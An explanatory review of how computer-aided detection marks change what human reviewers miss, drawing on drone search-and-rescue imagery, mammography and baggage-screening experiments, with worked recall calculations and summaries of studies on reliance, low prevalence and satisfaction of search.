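# Computer-aided cueing and missed uncued targets, from mammography to search imagery

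## What a detection cue is and how people review images with one

Search and rescue teams fly drones over mountains, forests and flooded rivers, photograph the ground, and search the photographs for a missing person or something the person left behind. In *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020) describe the workload of the Croatian mountain rescue service, whose drones take a picture every four seconds. That produces about 300 high-resolution images per flight and more than 2,000 per search day. Inspecting one image takes 5 to 45 seconds, depending on the terrain, so a single reviewer would need about 3 to 25 hours to inspect one day's photographs.

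Other searches produce more images. Murphy and Manzini (2023), in *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*, give a range of 1,000 to 50,000 images for a wide-area survey. After a flood in Texas, drone pilots collected about 27,000 thermal images along nine miles of a creek (DroneLife, 2025). In an NDTV article, *Why Drones, AI Still Struggle To Find Missing Flood Victims Quickly*, Murphy and Manzini calculate that reviewing 8,000 images from ten flights would take more than 22 hours at ten seconds per image. But they give one to three minutes as the typical time for a person to scan one drone image, and even at one minute each, the 8,000 images would take about 133 hours.

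Rescuers call reviewing search images "squinting". Murphy and Manzini note that squinters may already be tired from the search and tend not to examine the whole image. According to Gotovac and colleagues, the reviewers at a Croatian base camp are usually local members with too little training and no large monitors, and the mobile network is often too slow to send the photographs to someone better trained or equipped.

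Researchers have built programs that mark likely people in images because software can scan an image in under a second. The Croatian program is a neural network that its developers trained on aerial photographs with the people labelled. It scores each part of a new photograph, draws a box around every area that scores above a threshold, and then discards the boxes whose contents look most like natural surroundings. With a lower threshold, it marks more of the people but also more rocks and shadows.

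No such program marks every person. A reviewer who expects a box around each person may search the rest of the photograph less carefully, or not at all. Whether marks make reviewers more likely to miss unmarked people is a separate question from whether marks help reviewers find more people in total.

### Cues, targets and recall

A cue, or mark, is a box, circle or other sign that software places on an image where it calculates that a target is likely. In medicine, such software is usually called computer-aided detection, or CAD. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of these products, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers systems that mark, highlight or "in any other manner direct attention to portions of an image". A clinician still interprets the image and makes the decision.

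An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a rescue team runs an exercise with 20 volunteers lying on a hillside, and a drone takes 200 frames, 20 of which show one volunteer each. Prevalence, the share of images that contain a target, is 10%. The 16 volunteers the software marks are cued targets, and the other four are uncued targets. Detector recall, the share of real targets that the software marks, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The software also places 44 marks on rocks and bushes. Each of these marks is a false alarm, as is a reviewer's report of a person who is not there. If no frame has more than one mark, there are 60 flagged frames. Precision, the share of marks that fall on a real target, is 16 out of 60, or about 27%.

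A reviewer now searches all 200 frames. Reviewer recall is the share of the 20 volunteers that the reviewer reports. The table gives reviewer recall for the same frames with and without the marks.

| | Found without marks | Found with marks |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 volunteers the software marks | 10 | 14 |
| The 4 volunteers it leaves unmarked | 3 | 1 |
| All 20 | 13 (65%) | 15 (75%) |

The marks have done harm and good at once. The reviewer finds fewer of the uncued volunteers and more volunteers altogether. Reviewer recall is a weighted average:

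R = r × c + (1 − r) × u

Here r is detector recall, c is the share of cued targets that the reviewer finds, and u is the share of uncued targets that the reviewer finds. With marks, the overall find rate was 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75. The marks raised the find rate for cued volunteers by 25 percentage points and lowered it for uncued volunteers by 50, but there were four times as many cued volunteers. If the detector had marked only two thirds of all volunteers, and the reviewer's gains and losses had stayed the same, the two effects would have cancelled out. If it had marked fewer than that, the team would have found fewer volunteers than with no software.

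People also miss targets in unmarked images, so a missed uncued person is not by itself evidence that the marks had an effect. Showing an effect requires comparing how often people miss an uncued target in marked images with how often they miss the same target, or a similar one, in unmarked images.

Targets are also more common in exercises than in real searches. In the Croatian experiment with mountain rescuers, 23 of 203 staged frames (11%) contained people. The 2,000 frames from a real day of searching might show the missing person twice or not at all. Experiments with mammograms have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

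### Three ways of reviewing marked images

The effect of a mark depends partly on when the reviewer sees it. The FDA guidance lists timing among the factors that may change a clinician's performance, along with the size, shape and number of the marks and the clinician's knowledge of what the software can detect.

In concurrent review, the software processes the image first, and the marks are already there when the reviewer opens it. The reviewer can check the marks first, search the rest first, or go back and forth before recording a decision. The Croatian experiment used this method, with boxes already on the frame when it opened, and participants could zoom in and tag a person inside or outside a box. Airport screeners in some countries review cabin bags similarly. They look at the areas that the explosives detector has highlighted and decide whether they are harmless, according to CASRA's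 *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security-screening research. Other countries send every bag with an alarm straight to a secondary search.

In second-look review, the reviewer searches the plain image and reaches a provisional conclusion, then switches on the marks, looks again and makes a final decision. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe this as standard practice for radiologists reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The marks cannot influence where the radiologist looks during the first search because they are not yet on the screen. But this method saves little labour, since someone still has to search every image in full and then look a second time.

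Flagged-only review saves the most labour. The software processes every image, and the reviewer judges only those it marks. Airports screen hold baggage this way. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) explains that the explosives detector raises alarms and human screeners then inspect the alarmed bags. The US Transportation Security Administration described the same process, in which the image of an alarmed bag is sent to officers in a separate "resolution room" (TSA, 2008).

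European airports can now extend the method to cabin bags. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), a screener must view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. For images from explosives detection equipment, either a screener must view the image or software that detects prohibited items must analyze it, with every software alarm resolved to the screener's satisfaction. Bielby (2026) reported in April that one such product, made by Smiths Detection, had received European certification for "alarm-only" screening. The Netherlands and Germany had already given national approvals.

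The FDA classifies software as computer triage, not computer-assisted detection, if it labels some patients' scans normal and so removes them from the scans a clinician reads. It excludes such software from its guidance on detection marks.

Drone searchers have used flagged-only review as well. In 2023 the hiker Patricia Wu-Murad disappeared on a mountain trail in Japan, and her family asked the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, a group at Texas A&M University, to examine the drone imagery. Murphy and Manzini report that one detector cut 18,759 images to 1,377. People inspected those and passed four to the search teams. Anyone relying on that detector alone would have left 93% of the images unopened. A second program selected 5,234 images for inspection, and the drone teams had also looked through the imagery themselves, but nobody found her.

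A team can also end up reviewing only flagged images without choosing to. In their NDTV article, Murphy and Manzini describe an ideal system that ranks images by how strong the signs of a victim are and highlights where to look. If a team works down that ranking and runs out of time, it has in effect reviewed only what the software selected.

### Two ways of missing an uncued person

Suppose one of the four uncued volunteers in the 20-volunteer exercise appears in a frame that the software flagged because of a rock. The other three appear in frames with no mark.

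Under concurrent review of all 200 frames, each of the four volunteers appears on the reviewer's screen. If the reviewer misses one, the search failed because the reviewer looked at the boxes, moved on too early, or had trouble seeing the volunteer. A more careful reviewer could have found all four.

Under flagged-only review, the team opens 60 frames and avoids 70% of the viewing. It never sees the frames containing three of the volunteers, so it can find at most 17 of the 20, or 85%. These are the 16 cued volunteers and the one who happened to share a frame with a false alarm. The second term of the formula shrinks to (1 − r) × f × u, where f is the share of uncued targets that lie in flagged frames.

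Training, or a change in how and when the marks appear, might help people who search an image poorly. If the target is in a frame that no one opened, the team instead needs a better detector, a lower threshold, or a rule that someone looks at some of the unflagged frames. An experiment in which people see every image can measure how well they search around the marks, but not how many targets a working team would miss in frames it never opens. That loss depends on the detector's recall in the terrain being searched.

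In practice, review can fall between concurrent and flagged-only. A reviewer with access to all 200 frames may spend 30 seconds on each flagged frame and only glance at the others. This is nominally concurrent review, but the three volunteers in unflagged frames are almost as likely to be missed as in flagged-only review.

### Breast screening and baggage inspection

Most of what researchers know about marks comes from these two fields, and each adopted them for its own reasons. Patterson and Kunar cite estimates that readers miss 20 to 40% of cancers at initial breast screening. Having two radiologists read each mammogram is an effective safeguard, but it doubles the readings for a limited workforce while the number of women to screen grows. Developers offered CAD as a way to find more cancers and reduce radiologists' workload.

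Airports needed to find bombs and to screen large numbers of bags. After a bomb in a hold bag destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, they gradually introduced machines that detect explosives automatically. By 2008, according to the TSA, automated systems at busy US airports could handle thousands of bags an hour.

Search imagery poses the same basic difficulty as mammography and baggage screening. Reviewers look through many images, nearly all of which contain no target, and a missed target can lead to a death. False alarms waste time and effort in all three settings: a woman returns for tests she did not need, a bag goes through a further search, or a ground team climbs through debris to look at a plastic bag.

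The reviewers differ a great deal, though. Radiologists are specialist physicians, and European rules require baggage screeners to complete at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. Many of the people reviewing drone photographs are volunteers.

The images also differ. A mammogram shows one organ in a few standard views. The contents of a bag and their arrangement are hard to predict, so screeners have few expectations about where an object should appear, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on screeners. In that respect a bag resembles a hillside more than a mammogram does, but the scanner takes its pictures in the same way each time. The Wu-Murad imagery mixed photographs with video, and straight-down views with slanted ones, from different heights and times of day. Detectors work best on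 images like those in their training data, so a team flying over new terrain may have little idea how many people its software will leave unmarked.

Reviewers might learn from experience what their software overlooks, but rescuers have the least opportunity to do so. A screening radiologist sees many cancers over the years, and airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images so that screeners regularly see targets. A rescue team is looking for one person, who may be injured, half under a tree or covered in mud, and who may not be in the photographs at all. If the reviewers report nothing, they usually cannot tell whether the area was empty or they missed the person. Their decision still affects where teams search next. Gotovac and colleagues describe how Croatian search managers, after a first pass finds nothing, send teams back to the zones they consider poorly searched and widen the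 search area. A zone that reviewers have wrongly cleared can be left out of that second pass.

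## Why cues can raise misses among unmarked targets

Under concurrent review, an uncued person is on the screen the whole time, so if marks make reviewers miss that person more often, it must be by changing how they search or decide. Researchers have proposed four changes: marks pull attention away from the rest of the image, reviewers stop searching sooner, reviewers treat the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing is there, and finding one target makes reviewers less likely to find another. Several can happen on the same image, but each would produce a somewhat different pattern of misses.

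### Where reviewers look and when they stop

A mark can attract attention even when it carries no information. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) describes a 1993 experiment in which trainee radiologists briefly viewed chest X-rays with a circle around one region. Targets appeared inside the circle on half of the trials, so the circle didn't indicate whether a tumor was present. The trainees still became better at telling tumors from other shapes inside the circle, and worse at detecting tumors outside it. If diverted attention causes these misses, reviewers should mostly miss targets they never looked at, and marks that appear after a first full search should do little harm.

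A distracting object may also make people search less even if they don't look at it. Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, tracked the eyes of 40 people who had to say whether a display of eight lines contained a vertical blue one. On half the trials, one of the other lines was large and red. Participants looked at the red line less often than at an ordinary line. Yet when it was present, they made fewer eye movements before answering that there was no target, and they missed 6.5% of targets, compared with 4.2% without it.

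Unlike that red line, detection marks are often right. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) tested circles that sometimes surrounded the target. Their 163 participants, nearly all online volunteers, looked for a letter T among Ls on a cloudy background that resembled breast tissue. A third of the trials contained a T. One group saw no circles. Another saw a reliable circle, which surrounded the T on 75% of the trials that had one and a wrong letter on the rest. The last group saw an unreliable circle, which surrounded the T only 25% of the time.

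Participants with the reliable circle found 89% of the circled Ts but only 42% of the uncircled ones. Participants with the unreliable circle found 62% of the uncircled Ts, and the group without circles found 63%. The reliable circle also shortened searches. When the display held no T and the circle was on an L, the reliable-circle group took 3.3 seconds to answer, and the other two groups took about 4.5 seconds. The reliable-circle group was nearly as quick on displays with no circle, at 3.5 seconds, so part of the change was a general habit of searching less.

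If people stop early, then, they should spend little time on empty images, and a detector they have learned to trust should do more harm. Participants also had some reason to stop, because when the circle was on a wrong letter there was usually no T to find. The proportions in the design imply that a T was somewhere else on 20% of those trials with the reliable circle and 43% with the unreliable one. But people searched these 12-letter displays for only a few seconds, with little at stake. Moher and colleagues leave open whether people would stop as early when a miss mattered.

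### Silence as evidence, and second targets

A reviewer can look straight at a person the software has not marked and still not report them. For example, a reviewer working without software would report an orange patch under a tree because it might be a jacket, but a reviewer using software sees no box around the patch and does not report it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call this a raised diagnostic threshold, meaning that the reviewer demands stronger evidence before reporting something the software has not marked.

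A raised threshold should reduce all reports in unmarked places, including false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes that pattern in breast screening. When the software placed no marks, readers were less likely to call a woman back for tests, whether or not she had cancer. Less searching could produce the same pattern. But a raised threshold could also cause misses in second-look review, because a reader who knows that marks are coming may pass over a doubtful shape in the first search and wait to see whether the software marks it.

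People often call this complacency. Alberdi and colleagues object that the word blames the user and covers too many causes. In their own mammography study, readers made more errors with the software on some cases even though they reported mistrusting it. False marks can also cause misses when readers don't trust the software, because radiologists spend time and concentration working out why it marked a harmless spot that they could have spent on the rest of the image. Warning them against over-reliance would not recover that time. Warnings are also not enough to stop people using the marks. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told some participants not to use them, and those participants still made more errors when the marks were wrong.

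Finding one target and then missing another is an older problem that radiologists have discussed since the 1960s as "satisfaction of search". In search imagery, for example, a detector might mark a hiker's tent but not the hiker lying nearby. The reviewer then zooms in on the tent, records it and moves on to the next frame.

The name "satisfaction of search" comes from the idea that radiologists are satisfied once they find something that explains the image, and so stop searching. The evidence for this is mixed, according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. In one study, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. Another study found shorter searches, but its readers ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. More recent laboratory work found that people who searched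 for less time after the first target were more likely to miss another.

Some misses may also occur because people who have found one target keep looking for more of the same kind. Volunteers searching simulated baggage missed fewer second items when the two were identical, though they still missed some. People may also have too little attention or working memory left to find a second target, since they were better at finding it when the first disappeared from the display after they found it.

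All of these explanations require the reviewer to have found a real target first, so a box around a rock, which the reviewer rejects, should not cause satisfaction of search. The effect can therefore explain few misses in a search for one person who left nothing behind. It is more relevant to a flood with many victims, or to a fall that scattered clothing and equipment around a body.

### Compliance and reliance

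Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a system gives a warning, from reliance, which is taking no action when it gives none. A reviewer complies with a mark by examining that spot or reporting a target there, and relies on the software by leaving unmarked areas unsearched or dismissing what is in them.

Ideally, compliance would depend on the software's precision, the share of marks that are right, and reliance would depend on its negative predictive value, the share of unmarked images or places that contain no target. False alarms would then make people slower to act on marks, and detector misses would make them search unmarked areas more carefully.

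Experiments have supported only part of this. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some also had a spoken alert meant to signal failures. One version of the alert gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure, while another missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms.

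Students whose alert missed failures watched the gauge more closely, and their tracking suffered, but they responded to the alerts they got as quickly as students with a perfect alert. Students whose alert gave many false alarms took about 1.7 seconds to respond to a real alert, compared with 0.4 seconds for those with the perfect one. Their tracking was also worse before any alert had sounded, which suggests they kept checking the gauge even though, in their version, a silent alert always meant there was no failure. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier seen a similar shift in the eye movements of people flying simulated drones, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*.

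False alarms therefore weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses weakened only reliance. One explanation is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms lower their opinion of the whole system. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), tested this with 60 students who searched blurred grids of numbers for the digit 3. A red or green light before each grid indicated whether it contained a 3. The students learned after every answer whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were equally visible, but the asymmetry remained. In two of the groups, the green light was right 90% of the time. Students relied on it when the red light was right 95% of the time, but not when the red light was right 75% of the time. The experimenters suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false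 alarm, and so stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as they doubt the system for any reason.

A detector that often marks rocks might keep reviewers searching outside the boxes, which would help them find uncued people, but the time they spend on rocks leaves less time for that search. In an experiment with radiologists that Kneusel and Mozer cite, software with more false alarms increased misses among unmarked targets.

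A detector that marks only people standing in the open is more worrying, because it has high precision but low recall. Nearly every box is right, so reviewers have reason to trust the boxes, and if they behave like the students, they will also trust the unmarked areas. In a real search, they have almost no way to learn whom the software missed.

### When it makes sense to rely on silence

Relying on cues is sometimes reasonable. In the invented exercise with 20 volunteers, 17 of the 60 flagged frames (28%) contained a volunteer, compared with 3 of the 140 unflagged frames (about 2%). A reviewer with time for just 60 frames should therefore open the flagged ones.

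But a high negative predictive value does not show that a detector is good, because it can result simply from targets being rare. If a missing person appears in two of 2,000 frames, a program that never marks anything is useless, even though it is right about 99.9% of the frames.

The probability also changes as the review goes on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the missing person is in the imagery, in a single frame. The detector marks 80% of people, and reviewers find 80% of those it marks. At the start, there is a 40% chance that the person is present and marked, and a 10% chance that the person is present but unmarked. The team reviews every mark and finds nobody. The chance that they overlooked a marked person is now about 12%, and the chance that the person is present but unmarked has risen to about 15%. Starting with the marks made sense, but searching the unmarked areas is now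 a better use of the next hour than rechecking the marks, unless those areas would take far longer to search.

A similar calculation applies to the orange patch under the tree. Suppose the reviewer thinks it equally likely to be a person or a piece of litter. If the detector marks 80% of people and 10% of such litter, the chance that an unmarked patch is a person should fall from 50% to about 18%. But if the detector marks only 20% of people who are half hidden by branches, the chance should fall only to 47%. The reviewer needs to know the detector's recall for people hidden this way, because its average recall may mislead.

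### The balance between cued and uncued targets

Whether marks help overall depends on how the recall formula given earlier, r × c + (1 − r) × u, compares with recall on the same targets without marks. If an unaided reviewer finds shares c₀ and u₀ of the cued and uncued targets, recall without marks is r × c₀ + (1 − r) × u₀. Marks increase overall recall when

r × (c − c₀) > (1 − r) × (u₀ − u)

The break-even point is the detector recall at which the two sides are equal:

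r = (u₀ − u) / [(c − c₀) + (u₀ − u)]

For example, if marks raise the find rate from 70% to 80% for cued targets and lower it from 45% to 20% for uncued ones, the drop is 2.5 times the rise. The marks then increase the total number of targets found only if the detector's recall is above 0.25 / 0.35, or about 71%.

In flagged-only review, the loss also depends on f, the share of uncued targets that lie in flagged frames. When f is zero, the break-even point against a full review without software rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%. The table gives overall recall at three levels of detector recall.

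| Detector recall | Full review, no marks | Full review with marks | Flagged frames only, f = 0 | Flagged frames only, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67.5% | 74% | 72% | 73% |
| 80% | 65% | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 48% | 52% |

At 80% detector recall, flagged-only review with f at zero finds almost as many targets as a full unaided review, and it may take a fraction of the time. A team that could not finish the full review might well prefer it. At 60% recall, the team misses a fifth of the people that a full unaided review would have found.

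The example holds the four find rates fixed as detector recall changes, but real find rates would change too. How many people a reviewer finds without software cannot depend on the software, so the changing rates in the unaided column mean that the rows describe different sets of images, with more hard targets in the lower rows. Reviewers also adapt. In the experiment by Moher and colleagues, the formula gives 77% for the reliable circle, close to the 78% of Ts that participants found. With the same find rates, the break-even formula gives a detector recall of about 45%, which would suggest that a 25% detector does harm. But with the unreliable circle, participants searched the rest of the display properly and found 67% of the Ts, no worse than without circles. To get an accurate break-even point, a team would therefore need to measure find rates near the recall its own detector achieves.

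### False alarms and overlapping frames

More false alarms raise f. In the 20-volunteer exercise, 44 of the 200 frames had a false mark. If such marks fall at random, an uncued volunteer has about a 22% chance of being in a frame with one, and five times as many marks would raise that to about 67%. But the team would then also have to open about 67% of the empty frames, so raising f takes more viewing time. A reviewer who opens a frame because of a marked rock also still has to notice the unmarked person while the mark draws attention elsewhere.

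False marks do not fall at random. A person lying among boulders is more likely to share a frame with a false mark than a person in a smooth snowfield. If the extra marks come from lowering the detection threshold, r rises along with f.

Drone photographs often overlap, so the same person may appear in several frames. Suppose a detector marks a person in 60% of frames. If its misses are independent, it will miss a person who appears in three frames in all three only 6% of the time, so it will mark 94% of such people at least once. Now suppose the detector cannot find 20% of people in any frame, because they are under trees or covered in mud, and marks the others 75% of the time. It still marks 60% of appearances, but over three frames it marks only about 79% of people, and more frames cannot raise that above 80%. Overlap helps when a branch or a bad angle hid the person in one photograph,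 but does little when the person's clothes match the rocks from every angle.

### Targets that are hard for people as well

What hides a person from software often hides the person from human eyes too. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out what this means for mammography by treating the reader and the software as two parts of one system, each of which can catch what the other misses. For second-look review, they write the chance that both overlook a cancer as:

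P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the software and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases. In the figures above, detector recall is 80%, so the software misses 20% of targets, and an unaided reviewer misses 35%. If these failures were independent, both would miss the same 7% of targets. But the reviewer misses 55% of the targets that the software misses, so both miss the same 11%, and the covariance is 4 percentage points. Even the 11% figure assumes that the reviewer searches as carefully as before and correctly judges everything the software marks. Strigini and colleagues doubt that readers keep searching and judging marks so separate. For marks present from the start, they use the earlier weighted average, written for misses instead of finds.

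Average recall can therefore be a poor guide to which detector to buy. If reviewers already find 95% of people in bright jackets on open ground, marking those people can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. A program that marks fewer people overall, but more of the people reviewers overlook, could help more.

Shared difficulty also makes it easy to overstate the harm that marks do. In the worked example, reviewers with marks find 80% of cued targets and 20% of uncued ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. Of that gap, 25 points exist even without marks because the uncued targets are harder, and another 10 arise because marks help reviewers find cued targets. Only the remaining 25 points are harm, because marks reduce detection of uncued targets from 45% to 20%.

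Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, could separate that fall from the rest of the gap because they had 50 readers' decisions on the same 180 mammograms with and without the software. Moher and colleagues also used identical displays for all their groups, but they chose at random which Ts the circle would miss. Their design isolates the circle's effect on targets of ordinary difficulty. A real detector's misses are not a random sample, and marks could affect the hardest targets more, because a faint shape is easier to dismiss, or less, because reviewers would have missed most of them anyway.

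## Experiments with marked mammograms

Researchers can include known cancers in a set of mammograms, show the images with and without marks, and compare the miss rates. A cancer in such a set can be uncued in two ways, which much of the literature does not distinguish. The software may mark only other parts of the image (a wrong mark) or leave the whole image unmarked (a missing mark). Someone who sees a wrong mark has to examine and reject it, and may then wonder what else is there, whereas they may move on at once from an image with no marks.

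### Untrained observers

In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training as they searched for a letter hidden in cloudy visual noise. Half the images contained the target. For some participants, simulated CAD marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

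In one experiment, the marks mainly showed where the target might be. Participants with marks were better overall at telling whether a target was present, but they missed unmarked targets more often than participants without CAD missed equivalent targets. In the other experiment, the marks mainly helped participants decide whether something they had found was the target. These marks did not measurably improve performance or make participants miss measurably more unmarked targets. Yet in both experiments, participants with marks looked at less of the image.

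Searching less of an image therefore does not always mean more misses. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, found the same in second-look review. Their 52 non-expert participants searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcium specks, a possible sign of breast cancer. When participants knew that marks would follow, they covered less of the image in their first search than without software. They found more of the marked clusters, and their detection of unmarked clusters did not differ significantly.

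### When cancers are rare

In these experiments, targets were far more common than in breast screening, where fewer than 1% of mammograms show a cancer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching for tools among overlapping objects missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did.

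People who rarely see a target stop searching each image sooner and demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. This makes sense when nearly every image is empty, and it usually reduces false alarms. Eye tracking has shown that most of the extra misses happen because people stop before their eyes reach the target.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether the effect extends to specialists at work. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer, into the normal caseload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. This raised cancer prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing an inserted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%.

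The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and an average of 12% in the laboratory, where all six found seven of the 15 that colleagues had missed in the clinic. Software marks were available in both settings, so the marks cannot explain the difference.

However, the setting changed along with the prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had little effect on how well readers separated abnormal images from normal ones. The two results are compatible, because a reader can become less willing to report a cancer without becoming worse at telling cancers from normal tissue.

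### Wrong marks and missing marks

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, combined marks with rare targets in five experiments, each with 24 non-radiologists. They pasted cancers onto normal mammograms, in places where the cancers were clear to anyone who looked directly at them. Participants pressed one key if they thought a cancer was present and another if they thought there was none.

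Experiment 1 had no marks, and participants looked for one particular cancer that they had studied beforehand. They missed 0.7% of cancers when half the images contained one, and 10.2% when 2% of the images did. Experiment 2 added a red box to some images, visible from the start. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had a box around it, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. Boxes also appeared on 24% of the normal images. The experimenters told participants that the box would most likely highlight the cancer if there was one, but that it could be wrong or absent. In the low-prevalence part, each participant judged 5,000 images over five sessions.

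Experiments 3 to 5 made the target less predictable. Participants looked for any of four cancers and four benign masses, and after reporting a mass they said which type it was. Experiment 3 had no marks, and Experiment 4 added boxes in the same proportions as before. Experiment 5 repeated the high-prevalence part of Experiment 4 with new participants, to check that habits from thousands of nearly empty images had not carried over. The table gives the percentage of cancers that participants missed.

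| Experiments compared | Images with a target | No software | Correct mark | Wrong mark | Missing mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, one known cancer | 50% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 and 2, one known cancer | 2% | 10.2 | 5.6 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| 3 and 4, several masses | 50% | 8.5 | 2.1 | 24.8 | 13.5 |
| 3 and 4, several masses | 4% | 20.0 | 3.0 | 24.4 | 16.3 |
| 3 and 5, several masses | 50% | 8.5 | 2.6 | 17.7 | 14.6 |

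When participants searched for one known, rare cancer, missing marks did the most harm. Participants missed 25.8% of cancers on unmarked images, significantly more than the 10.2% that other participants missed without software. They missed 14.8% when the marks were wrong, but differences between the two groups could explain the gap between that figure and 10.2%.

In the low-prevalence part of Experiment 2, participants had more reason to keep searching after rejecting a box than when an image had no box. About one in 60 images whose box did not surround a cancer had a cancer elsewhere, while about one in 190 images without a box contained a cancer.

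But the same threefold difference existed in Experiment 4, where the results reversed. Participants looking for several kinds of mass missed 24.4% of rare cancers when the mark was wrong and 16.3% when it was missing. Kunar and colleagues conclude that both failures produce more misses than having no software. The known cancer and high-prevalence results fit that conclusion, but in Experiment 4 participants missed more rare cancers without software (20.0%) than when the mark was missing.

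Differences in how willing people were to report a mass complicate the comparison. In the low-prevalence part of Experiment 4, participants reported one on 47% of normal images with a box and 32% of those without, compared with 13% of normal images in Experiment 3. Since participants never had to point to the mass, someone who overlooked the cancer but mistook the tissue in the box for a mass still scored a correct detection. If people who overlooked a cancer answered "present" as often as they did on normal images, the true miss rate would be about 23% without software, about the same (24%) with a missing mark, and twice as high (46%) with a wrong mark.

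False alarms were rare in Experiment 2, so this kind of artefact cannot explain the harm from missing marks there. Most likely, either a missing mark or a misplaced one can cause misses, and the task determines which does more harm. People may skim images that have no box when the target is easy to recognize, but when they have to puzzle over everything they find, a box in the wrong place takes up their effort.

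Marks also affected how participants classified the cancers they noticed. In Experiment 4, when participants correctly reported a mass, they identified 74% of cancers as cancers if there was no mark, but only 60% if the mark was elsewhere. Kunar and colleagues suggest that participants assumed anything outside the marked area was probably benign.

Whether the marks helped overall also depended on the task. The total miss rates below are weighted by how often each kind of mark occurred. For the rare known cancer, participants missed about 11.5% with marks and 10.2% without. For rare cancers among several masses, they missed about 10% with marks and 20% without, but their false alarm rate rose from 13% to about 36%, so some of that gain came from reporting cancer more often, whether or not it was present. In Experiment 5, the total miss rate was about 8%, almost the same as without software,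 and false alarms did not increase.

These participants usually answered in one or two seconds, and each image timed out after ten. They had little at stake, and they could learn what a handful of masses looked like, which no radiologist can do for cancer in general. Still, the basic result has held up in this kind of task. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson again found more misses and false alarms with wrong marks in every experiment, including those with rare cancers.

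Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, used another artificial task modeled on breast screening, again with eye tracking. Ordinary marks made people more likely to miss unmarked targets, and this effect was larger when targets were rare. An interactive system had no such effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cautions that the experimenters compared each system with searching without software, but never compared the two systems directly.

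### Radiologists and older software

Training alone does not seem to prevent these effects, even though specialists know how varied cancers look and have a routine for searching an image. In the 1993 experiment by Krupinski and colleagues, an uninformative circle on a chest X-ray made trainee radiologists worse at detecting tumors elsewhere in the image. But the trainees saw each image too briefly to make up for the distraction by searching longer.

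In *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments*, Zheng and colleagues (2001) tested seven radiologists under more realistic conditions. The radiologists read 120 cases, 85 of which contained a cancer sign, once without marks and four times with marks of varying accuracy. The marks covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

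The most accurate marks improved the radiologists' performance. As the marks became less accurate, performance fell and radiologists missed more abnormalities in the unmarked areas. In the letter search by Moher and colleagues, by contrast, an unreliable circle did no harm because people largely disregarded it. A radiologist cannot so easily disregard a mark that might be on a cancer. With two false marks on every image, radiologists spend much of their effort examining and rejecting them. Prevalence was about 71%, so the radiologists also had good reason to expect an abnormality in most cases.

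In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi and colleagues (2004) chose cases on which real software had failed. Twenty British film readers judged 60 cases with the software's marks, and 19 other readers judged the same cases without them. Half the cases had cancer, and the software had correctly marked only half of the cancers. Readers with marks detected fewer cancers overall, and the difference was greatest for cancers without a correct mark.

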